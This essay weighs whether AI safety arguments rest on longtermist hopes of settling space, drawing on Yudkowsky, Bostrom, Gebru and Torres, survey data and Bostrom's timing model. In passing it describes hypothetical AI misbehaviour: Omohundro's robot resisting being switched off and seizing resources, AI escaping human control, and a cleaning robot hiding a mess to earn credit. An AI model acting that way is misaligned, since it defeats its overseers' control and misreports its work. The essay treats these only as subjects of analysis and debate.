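Seven of the ten works contain at least one cosmic passage, so defenders can't dismiss such passages as isolated. But Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote six of those seven. Few others were writing on the subject at the time. In 2006 Yudkowsky apologized for relying on his own analysis, because as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite". If two people wrote much of the early literature, their hopes were typical of it, even if later researchers came to think differently.

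The passages also differ from the ones critics quote. Six of the works bring up space to show what a badly designed machine might do with it. Enormous numbers of future people are prominent only in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and *Superintelligence*, whose passages most resemble Torres's examples.

### Six billion people and octillions more

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is hard to classify because he values both living people and the cosmic future within a few lines. He asks what a superintelligence should do if someone learned to control one. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would ask for if he knew that.

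Yudkowsky would have the machine do something similar for all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, then act on the wishes they shared. He calls these shared wishes our coherent extrapolated volition.

When he explains his motives, Yudkowsky first says that he values "the six billions now in jeopardy, their lives and liberties". He then names the future of humankind, which he describes as "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives", with stars and galaxies for cities. He writes that this future might seem to matter far more than six billion people, but adds that the living carry the seed from which the rest will grow and have the right to make some of the key decisions.

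Critics could quote this passage fairly. It is written in the first person in a founding work on AI, without a qualifier such as "for standard utilitarians". An octillion is 10^27, so a total utilitarian who accepted that number would count the future as more than 10^17 times as important as everyone alive in 2004.

Yet Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't follow that arithmetic. Only the billions of people who already exist would have a say in what the machine does, not the octillions yet to be born. He refuses to program any moral theory into it, including total utilitarianism, because the programmers might be wrong, and he says they deserve no more influence than anyone else. If humanity's considered wish were to stay on Earth, the machine would have no instruction to settle space.

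The essay is also relevant to Torres's complaint that the designers of this future ignored what Muslims, disabled people and people outside the West might want. Yudkowsky wants to include everyone, and he discusses how to treat infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. But Muslims appear in the essay mainly as imaginary al-Qaeda programmers who hope that Islam will spread through the galaxies. He asks what advice these programmers would give an atheist building a superintelligence, and concludes that they would tell him not to trust his present beliefs. Yudkowsky uses the thought experiment to argue for humility, but makes little attempt in it to learn what actual Muslims want.

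Toward the end, Yudkowsky bars his readers from arguing on his mailing list about what world the machine would create unless they have donated to his institute. Ten dollars buys 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 buys the right to argue until the Singularity. He thinks such talk distracts from the technical work, which he considers far more urgent. A defender can cite this as evidence that his priority was preventing disaster, but a critic can reply that he wouldn't have needed to restrict utopian talk unless his readers were very fond of it.

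### When the machine settles space

In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom argues that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal. He also argues that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. As an example, he describes a superintelligence that sends self-replicating probes in every direction at a fraction of the speed of light. He uses the same example in *Superintelligence*.

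Here a cosmic passage directly supports the claim that AI is dangerous. But if no machine could ever leave Earth, an AI that wanted more energy and matter would have to get them here, where people need them too. The conflict would be worse, since neither side could go anywhere else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doesn't need the probes to argue that an AI's pursuit of resources could lead to human extinction. He points out that our bodies are made of useful atoms and that we depend on other resources nearby.

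The possibility of space settlement offers some hope, because an AI with a galaxy to explore might leave us alone. But Yudkowsky expects it to use up Earth's energy first, as he argued on Bankless. Bostrom's probes mainly show how much an AI might try to acquire. They matter more for the scale of the loss, because an AI that took the stars would deprive our descendants of them.

On the last page of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom hopes for "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". A critic who quotes this describes the book accurately, but a reader could accept every earlier chapter on the danger of AI without sharing that hope.

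"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains nothing similar. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking vases, or cover up a mess to earn credit for a clean room. Amodei, Olah and colleagues mention the extreme scenarios that others had discussed, but write that researchers can study accidents productively without them. The paper shows that they could explain their research to other engineers in terms of ordinary machines that behave in unintended ways. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the omission of a cosmic future doesn't prove that none of them hoped for one.

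### Three claims about AI risk

The case for working on AI risk before anything else combines three claims:

- AI more capable than people may escape human control.
- If it did, it could kill everyone.
- Preventing this should take priority over other causes.

Most arguments for the claim about control concern engineering. In Omohundro's best-known example, a chess-playing robot will win more games if nobody switches it off and if it has more computing power. Unless its designers prevent it, the robot therefore has reasons to resist being switched off and to take resources from others. Omohundro calls tendencies like these "drives". They don't depend on the robot having human emotions or on anyone's plans for the distant future.

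Yudkowsky compares AI research with building bridges. Engineers can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will hold a 30-ton truck, but they can choose a design they understand and add a margin of safety. Researchers who assemble an AI from methods that happen to work, without knowing why, can't offer the same assurance. He thinks the greatest danger is that they will wrongly believe their system is friendly.

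Yudkowsky traces this error to evolution. If a complex mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the ability would rarely work and natural selection could hardly build on it. Complex abilities that do evolve therefore end up in nearly everyone. Because other people's minds work much like our own, we predict what they will do by imagining ourselves in their place, and we do the same with machines. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about a computer that could sense every square centimeter of Earth at once and found that they still pictured it as having human limitations.

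A skeptic might answer that today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could make them more like us than Yudkowsky expected. Both sides can argue this question about how AI works without mentioning space or future generations.

The claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't logically depend on a cosmic premise. It does assume that a superintelligence would be very capable, and that assumption also makes space settlement more believable. Someone who expects a machine to master molecular manufacturing in a few weeks will find it easier to imagine both human extinction and a fleet of interstellar probes. Someone who thinks intelligence can't overcome shortages of time, equipment and experimental data will doubt both. Reading about cosmic futures may therefore have made some people more willing to believe in the danger, even though it gives them no additional evidence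 for it.

The claim about priority is different because ranking AI safety above malaria or poverty requires deciding whose lives count and how much difference another dollar or researcher would make. The number of people who could live in the future can change that ranking.

### What 80 million expected deaths leave undecided

With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to

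0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths.

This estimate excludes future people and is still higher than the death toll of the Second World War. Someone who accepted it would have good reason to worry about AI even if they thought nobody would ever live on Mars.

Whether they should put AI first still depends on what it costs to reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours reported in 2017 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, saved a life for about $7,500. At that rate, saving 80 million people would cost $600 billion, if the charity could spend so much equally well. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be the better way to save lives only if it cost less than $600 billion.

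Estimates of that cost vary widely. 80,000 Hours suggested that spending $100 billion on existential risks of all kinds could reduce them by more than one percentage point over a century. It assumed a population of 10 billion, so one point was worth 100 million lives at $1,000 each. Greg Lewis's more detailed estimate was about $300,000 per life, 300 times as much. At that cost, mosquito nets would save 40 times as many lives for the same money. 80,000 Hours thought Lewis was too cautious, partly because he put the risk of extinction over the century at only 1%. But it admitted that its own number was an informed guess, while the one for mosquito nets rested on far more research.

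The number of deaths also depends on when the catastrophe happens. If AI killed everyone in 2100, most people alive now would already have died of something else, so someone who counts only existing people should count far fewer than 80 million deaths for each percentage point. The number would not fall much if they also counted people who will be born anyway.

Counting expected deaths also leaves out fairness. A donor might think that a child who will probably die of malaria this year has a stronger claim to help than eight billion people who each face a slightly higher risk. Critics who want attention for harms that AI already causes could make a similar argument, and the calculation can't settle whether they are right.

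80,000 Hours thought existential risks were plausibly the top priority even for the sake of people alive today, but it wrote that the "main reason to safeguard civilisation" was to benefit future generations. To show how many people that could be, it used Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people on Earth, and it mentioned other planets only briefly. Its ranking depended on future people, but not on their settling space.

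### Did longtermists drop Bostrom's assumptions?

Belfield argued that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had restated longtermism without Bostrom's more unusual ethical assumptions. In *The Precipice*, for instance, Ord connects longtermism with conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past, so readers can agree with him without being total utilitarians.

Belfield thought Ord's "Long Reflection" was another crucial change. This is a proposed period in which people would decide what to do with their potential once humanity is safe. Its supporters suggest that nobody should settle much of space or re-engineer the species until it is over. Belfield wrote that if humanity then chose to remain human and never leave Earth, longtermists could regard this as one way of using its potential rather than as destroying it.

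Belfield also answered Torres's charge that longtermists must favor more technology of every kind to reach the stars. He said that longtermists more often recommend speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

Belfield overstates the break, though the differences of emphasis are real. Bostrom had already argued in 2013 that many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk. Ord devotes the last chapter of *The Precipice* to how long humanity might last and how many galaxies it might reach. He has already made his case in other ways by then, and he presents the chapter as a vision of what we could achieve, so a reader who rejects the vision can still accept his case.

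Greaves and MacAskill changed less. Their estimate for AI safety uses a figure of 10^24 future people, a hundred million times as many as Bostrom thought could live on Earth over a billion years, so it still depends on people living in space or in computers.

Torres answers defenses like Belfield's by saying that Bostrom's influence is a fact of intellectual history. Some evidence for this outside Torres's essays comes from 80,000 Hours, which acknowledged that it drew "heavily" on Bostrom's 2013 article when it compared existential risks with other problems. Since the charity advises people on what to do with their lives, this is better evidence of influence than a citation in a philosophy journal. But the main text of its guide doesn't require readers to accept Bostrom's figure of 10^52 digital lives, and people can learn from an article that extinction matters while ignoring its largest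 numbers.

Bostrom still listed "Astronomical Waste" and the 2013 article among his selected papers in August 2026. On the same page he remarks that his old *Transhumanist FAQ* "feels like from another era", but he makes no such comment about "Astronomical Waste". This suggests that he hasn't disowned the paper, but it is little evidence of what safety researchers read.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence

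Bostrom left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, including aliens, simulated worlds and digital minds with moral status. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyze the question from an impersonal perspective too, but postponed that analysis to keep the paper short and might never return to it.

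He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so ordinary deaths reach 80 million in roughly 15 months. One percentage point of extinction risk carries the same number of expected deaths. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, a 15-month delay would have to reduce the risk by about one percentage point to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed.

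Bostrom's timing model is more exact. Before superintelligence, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate m₁ falls to 1/1,400. The risk that a launch kills everyone begins at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. If research reduces the risk by 20% a year, r is about 0.223. People should then wait 7.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, 3.2 years if it is 20%, and not wait if it is 5%.

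In both cases where waiting is better, the model's optimal launch time is when the risk has fallen to about 9.8%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the one person in forty who would die in the meantime. But a 9.8% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 780 million expected deaths, nearly ten times the toll that seemed alarming when we considered a single percentage point. Launching is still optimal in the model because those deaths are weighed against the chance of living for more than a thousand years.

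Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People should usually wait longer if they are reluctant to gamble the life they have, and less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after someone builds an AGI, because researchers could then test the actual system. This often favors a pause of a few months or years between building the system and fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

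Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay further. This argument is unexpected from a writer whom critics accuse of neglecting the poor, but it assumes that a successful launch would extend their lives too. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would gain most from it. Someone who expected the companies or their governments to keep the benefits could accept his formula and still reject his conclusion.

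Bostrom lists many ways even a well-timed pause could go wrong in practice, such as driving research into secret military programs or turning a temporary ban into a permanent one. He is least worried by a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since it would end when a competitor caught up. Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

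People who care only about the living would prefer a very long pause only if they thought the danger close to certain, as Yudkowsky does, or doubted that superintelligence would do much for anyone. Anyone else who prefers such a pause has to give weight to people not yet born, but can do so without assuming that anyone settles space. If 10^14 people will live on Earth, removing a 10% risk of extinction saves 10^13 of them in expectation, while about 6 billion people would die of ordinary causes during a century of waiting.

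## Whether the passages show what drives AI safety

The argument for AI safety doesn't depend on space settlement, but the people who make it might still care mostly about that goal. Their publications can't show whether they do, because authors choose what to publish. Torres told Sirius in 2023 that longtermists know their vision sounds "kind of nuts" and do their best to avoid mentioning their real goals in public. If so, we can learn more from their private statements, survey answers and funding decisions than from their publications.

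### A conversation about tiny chances

At the 2023 Truthdig event, Gebru described a private conversation from more than ten years earlier. An acquaintance had told her about an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel said in his keynote speech that anyone who wanted to save the world had to work on AI. The acquaintance explained that even if there was only a minute chance that anyone would build a superintelligence, and only a tiny chance that it would want to wipe us out, preventing this was the most important thing to do, "because there will be so many people in the future". Gebru thought this was ridiculous.

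This is some of the critics' most direct evidence, because the acquaintance gave future people as the reason for working on AI. The argument, as Gebru remembers it, also depends on counting those people. If each of the two chances is one in a million, the chance of disaster is 10^-12, and the expected toll among 8 billion living people is 0.008 deaths. If 10^16 people could live in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. Someone who thought the chances were this small and cared only about people now alive would have no reason to work on AI.

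But Gebru was recalling what one person had told her in about 2013. She didn't say whether Thiel had given the same reason, or whether her acquaintance ever worked on AI safety. Ozy Brennan, in the 2024 Asterisk essay, denies that any significant number of people reshape their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan says that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon, well before 2100. Gebru and Brennan could both be right, since Brennan was describing the field about a decade after Gebru's conversation.

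### Musk's repost and Altman's warnings

On May 24, 2022, Elon Musk retweeted a post that linked to "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Two months later, Torres centered a Salon essay, *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), on the retweet. Torres correctly attributes the praise to the original tweet. Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* reports that Musk reposted the link "with this line", which a reader could easily take for his own comment. Torres concedes that not every retweet is an endorsement but thinks this one looks like it. The Salon essay also quotes Bostrom's priority line with the words "for standard utilitarians", which Torres had cut in 2021.

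Musk's own statements are better evidence. In a TED interview that Torres quotes, Musk said that his "driving philosophy" was to "expand the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital. In August 2022 he called MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* a "close match for my philosophy". Musk evidently likes these ideas. Torres goes further and argues that Musk's decisions make the most sense if he is a longtermist of Bostrom's kind.

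In "Astronomical Waste," the article Musk shared, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should accept an enormous delay for a small gain in safety. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, then announced his own AI company the same year. Bostrom's argument supports signing the letter, but it supports starting the company only if Musk thought that doing so would make AI safer. Musk's hurry to reach Mars fits the argument better than the company does, if a colony there would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth.

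At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever he feels he can't control a company that is trying to build AGI. By her account, he did so after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and again when OpenAI was getting large sums from Microsoft. This explanation requires only that Musk wants control, so if she is right, he may find longtermism convenient without being motivated by it.

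Critics also cite a remark about galaxies by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. But he has described AI as a threat to human survival. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and added that humans "may go away" if they are no longer the fittest species. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In a more recent post, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI, although Platformer finds existential language there too.

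Someone who had never thought about other galaxies could have written the 2015 warning or signed the 2023 statement. Torres could reply that Altman chose these words for the public. But he may also have chosen his remark about galaxies for the public, and that remark is much shorter.

### What the money shows

Gebru also complained that people with these views, once on the fringe of AI where other researchers could avoid them, were a decade later funding so much of the field that researchers had to deal with them. If that is right, the hopes of a few donors could shape the work of researchers who don't share them. A researcher might study chatbots' lies out of interest in the problem, while a donor pays for the work to help bring about a future with trillions of digital people. Critics could then use donors' aims to explain much of what the field does, without making claims about most researchers'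 motives.

But most of the critics' examples concern companies that build AI. Gebru named Musk and Thiel among the billionaires who funded DeepMind. Torres told Sirius that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence after finishing his doctoral thesis, and that he spoke at Singularity Summit conferences. This suggests that Legg was comfortable with singularitarians and that they valued his work, but it doesn't show which of their hopes, if any, he shared.

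Those hopes can differ greatly. In the same interview, Torres said that transhumanists first cared about the posthuman future because they might live forever in it, and that they turned to the far future during the 2000s as they realized how many people it could contain. Torres thinks many technology billionaires still connect the vision with their own survival. A donor who wants to live forever and a donor who wants humanity to have 10^58 descendants might support the same laboratory. But if superintelligence took an extra century to build, the first donor would probably die before it arrived, while the second would lose almost nothing.

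In Asterisk, Brennan offers a different kind of financial evidence. Large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy generally support both charities that mainly help people alive now and charities that mainly help future people. Brennan compares this to apple picking, where you do best by taking the easy apples from many trees. Even if the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, donors may run out of good ways to improve it.

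Diminishing returns can't explain this mixture if donors take the largest estimates literally. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, and assuming mosquito nets cost $5,000 per life saved, a dollar spent on AI safety does 50 trillion times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, leaving aside any effect the nets have on the distant future. The returns to AI safety would have to fall by that factor before nets became the better choice. The funders probably don't decide by this arithmetic. That helps Brennan's side, because it suggests that people can fund AI safety and know Bostrom's calculations without basing their decisions on them.

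### What surveys have asked

The most detailed survey evidence comes from effective altruists, many of whom don't work on AI. Pedersen and Moss (2025) analyzed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Roughly 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly.

Respondents also used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate several ideas. Two are close to what the critics describe:

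- What matters most in doing good is how our actions affect the distant future.
- "Most expected value in the future" comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings.

The average response to the statement about the long-term future was neutral, but respondents were split into two groups. On digital minds, the average respondent mildly disagreed, and answers clustered around "strongly disagree" and "neither agree or disagree", which suggests that fewer than half agreed. If so, at least 20% of all respondents rated AI risks highly without agreeing with the statement about digital minds, even if everyone who did agree also rated AI risks highly.

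The survey also contains evidence for the critics. People who agreed with either idea tended to give AI risks a higher priority and global poverty and climate change a lower one. The connection was stronger for AI than for other existential risks. We would expect this if longtermism led people to AI safety, but also if people first became worried about AI and then picked up longtermism after joining a community where it was common. Between 2022 and 2024, the priority respondents gave to AI risks rose, while their agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point. The fall is too small to prove much, but it doesn't suggest that growing enthusiasm for longtermism explains the growing concern about AI.

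Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*, reports the averages:

| Use of resources | All respondents | Highly engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% |

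Even highly engaged members, who have probably heard the longtermist arguments most often, would give more than half of the resources to near-term causes. Someone who acted strictly on Bostrom's multiplication would give these causes almost nothing, unless supporting them also improved the far future.

In the comments on *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, a reader asked why anyone would classify AI risk as a longtermist cause. Many effective altruists think AI could be dangerous within ten years, and the reader thought most of them considered this reason enough to worry. The reply was that people who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes. But the survey labeled this category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a respondent who only feared being killed by AI in 2030 could reasonably have put money there. The link between AI priorities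 and the statement about the long-term future is better evidence, because that statement doesn't mention catastrophes.

There is less evidence about alignment researchers themselves. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 of them for the company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). The company also surveyed effective altruists. About 30% of that group agreed that the movement's recent shift toward longtermism was positive, and about 35% disagreed.

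A critic of this result argued in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the movement as a whole isn't lukewarm about longtermism, because highly engaged members favor longtermist causes and less engaged members don't. The AE Studio team replied that almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged. The two findings are compatible, since a person could think AI deserves the most money and still regret how far the movement has shifted toward longtermism.

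Another reader asked whether effective altruists regarded AI safety as an exclusively longtermist cause or expected a catastrophe soon. The team replied that it couldn't tell from the questions it had asked. None of these surveys included a question about why people work on AI safety. A better survey could include questions about whether safety researchers would still do the work if they learned that humanity would never leave Earth, or if only people now alive counted. People don't always know their own motives, but their answers would be more informative about them than more quotations from Bostrom.

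### Gebru on Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern machine learning, don't fit the critics' explanation well. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that they had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres recalled that people in the movement had struggled for years to convince them that superintelligence mattered. By 2023 both scientists were warning about it.

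Gebru thought their social connections might help explain this. One of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded OpenAI, and Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She also wondered whether scientists are drawn to such warnings because they want to feel important. None of these possible explanations involves a wish to fill the universe with posthumans. A simpler explanation is that the two men found the danger more believable after AI improved.

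Gebru also recalled that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his. She had lost her job over those concerns, so her anger is easy to understand. But if Hinton was outside the TESCREAL bundle, he could rank extinction above the harm AI already does without any cosmic hopes, just by thinking that everyone's death was likely enough and much worse. Critics can call that judgment mistaken or callous, but neglect of present harm isn't reliable evidence of a cosmic motive.

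### Brennan and other defenders

Brennan does think the TESCREAL label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but Brennan says both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice something Americans take for granted, that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and equality before the law. People in Silicon Valley may overlook their own shared assumptions in the same way.

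But a person can join a conversation without accepting everything others in it assume. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the bundle's beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. The survey answers about digital minds support Brennan's objection.

Torres answered a similar complaint in an FAQ published at about the same time as Brennan's essay. Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals, for example, would not count. That exception does not cover the person Brennan describes, who works on AI risk without wanting a posthuman future.

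Torres was more cautious when Sirius asked whether most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley believed in trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many wouldn't even use the word "transhumanism", and didn't know whether they would call conquering space the most important moral task, but had a "strong suspicion" that these ideas were "the water that these people swim in". Brennan says much the same about shared assumptions, though without Torres's alarm. The suspicion is plausible, but it is about a shared intellectual background, and people with the same background can work for different reasons.

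James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the TESCREAL label from the left. In the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that the label is a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. On the podcast Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they discussed the acronym, the limits of what the program calls "bourgeois futurism", and possible alternatives to it.

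It is unfair to call most of the critics' work a conspiracy theory, since Gebru and Torres rely largely on published books, public conferences and reported donations. The objection that TESCREAL combines incompatible tenets is stronger, because someone who wants personal immortality and someone who wants the largest possible future population may want AI companies to move at very different speeds, even if both call themselves transhumanists.

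Hughes, a transhumanist and democratic socialist, is a counterexample. Torres told Sirius that such people exist but that Hughes has had little influence compared with Bostrom. Torres added that the word "TESCREALism" is meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, aspects Torres considers the most influential now. Critics may choose to write about the worst parts of a movement, but the ugly passages they find there can't show what the rest of it is like. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly called the account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

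Brennan's boldest claim is that the disagreement is about facts. People worry more about AI than about climate change if they think AI might drive us extinct within 30 years, and less if they don't. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Longtermism could even make climate change more important. If Ord is right that climate change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, Brennan thinks longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. They believe other dangers are greater, so they don't campaign for one.

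Since Brennan wrote this, Torres has agreed that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though not that anyone is close to building one. Much of Torres's dispute with AI safety researchers is therefore about forecasts. But Brennan underestimates the role of philosophy. We can't use a forecast to decide whether reducing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth a career. Torres would also oppose a superintelligence that people could control, because Torres expects it to lead to the end of our species.

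### The origin of a belief and its truth

Gebru and Torres trace the hopes behind AGI to transhumanism, and transhumanism to eugenics. Even if this history is correct, it doesn't follow that AI is safe, because whether a machine would resist being switched off depends on how the machine works, not on who first worried about it.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a defender's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same kind of history against the critics. It argues that almost everything Gebru and Torres say about the bundle echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, including debates about the Christian doctrine of postmillennialism. If suspicious origins could refute a belief, both sides might have to give up their positions.

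Motives can still affect how much we should trust a warning. Suppose transhumanists would predict a catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous. Their prediction should then neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger. We would have to rely on other evidence, such as experiments on AI systems and the judgment of people who don't share the transhumanists' hopes.

### A choice between two disasters

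Motives are more useful for predicting what a movement will do when the interests of living people conflict with humanity's long-term potential. Suppose that a foundation concerned with AI can afford only one of two projects. One would make it less likely that somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people, after which civilization recovers. This project lowers the risk by one percentage point. The other would make it less likely that AI kills everyone, but lowers that risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people now alive and 10^14 who could live later, the expected benefits are:

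- preventing the virus: 0.01 × 10^9 = 10 million living people saved
- preventing extinction: 0.0005 × 8 × 10^9 = 4 million living people saved
- preventing extinction, with future people included: 0.0005 × 10^14 = 50 billion lives

A foundation that wanted to save as many living people as possible would pay to prevent the virus. One that gave equal weight to future people would pay to prevent extinction, unless it thought the virus would also seriously damage the long-term future. A foundation's published reasons for many such decisions would be good evidence of what it cares about. Even then, we couldn't conclude that it hoped to settle space, because 10^14 people could live on Earth over a million years.

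Torres told Sirius about a real plan that seems to reflect similar priorities. Sam Bankman-Fried's brother and another person at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had discussed buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed up to 99.9% of humanity. Such a refuge might allow civilization to recover, but it would do nothing for nearly everyone alive today. It could also save the planners and their friends, so we can't tell whether they were thinking of humanity's potential or their own survival.

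Even a sincere statement of principle may not predict what someone will do. In Asterisk, Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that ethicists mostly ignore their philosophical conclusions in daily life. Brennan thinks rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs, and admits that this is the source of the danger. But they also talk about "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become too extreme. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and also give a fifth of their salaries to buy mosquito nets. Brennan concedes that they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. An outsider who knows only which arguments they find persuasive can't predict where they will stop.
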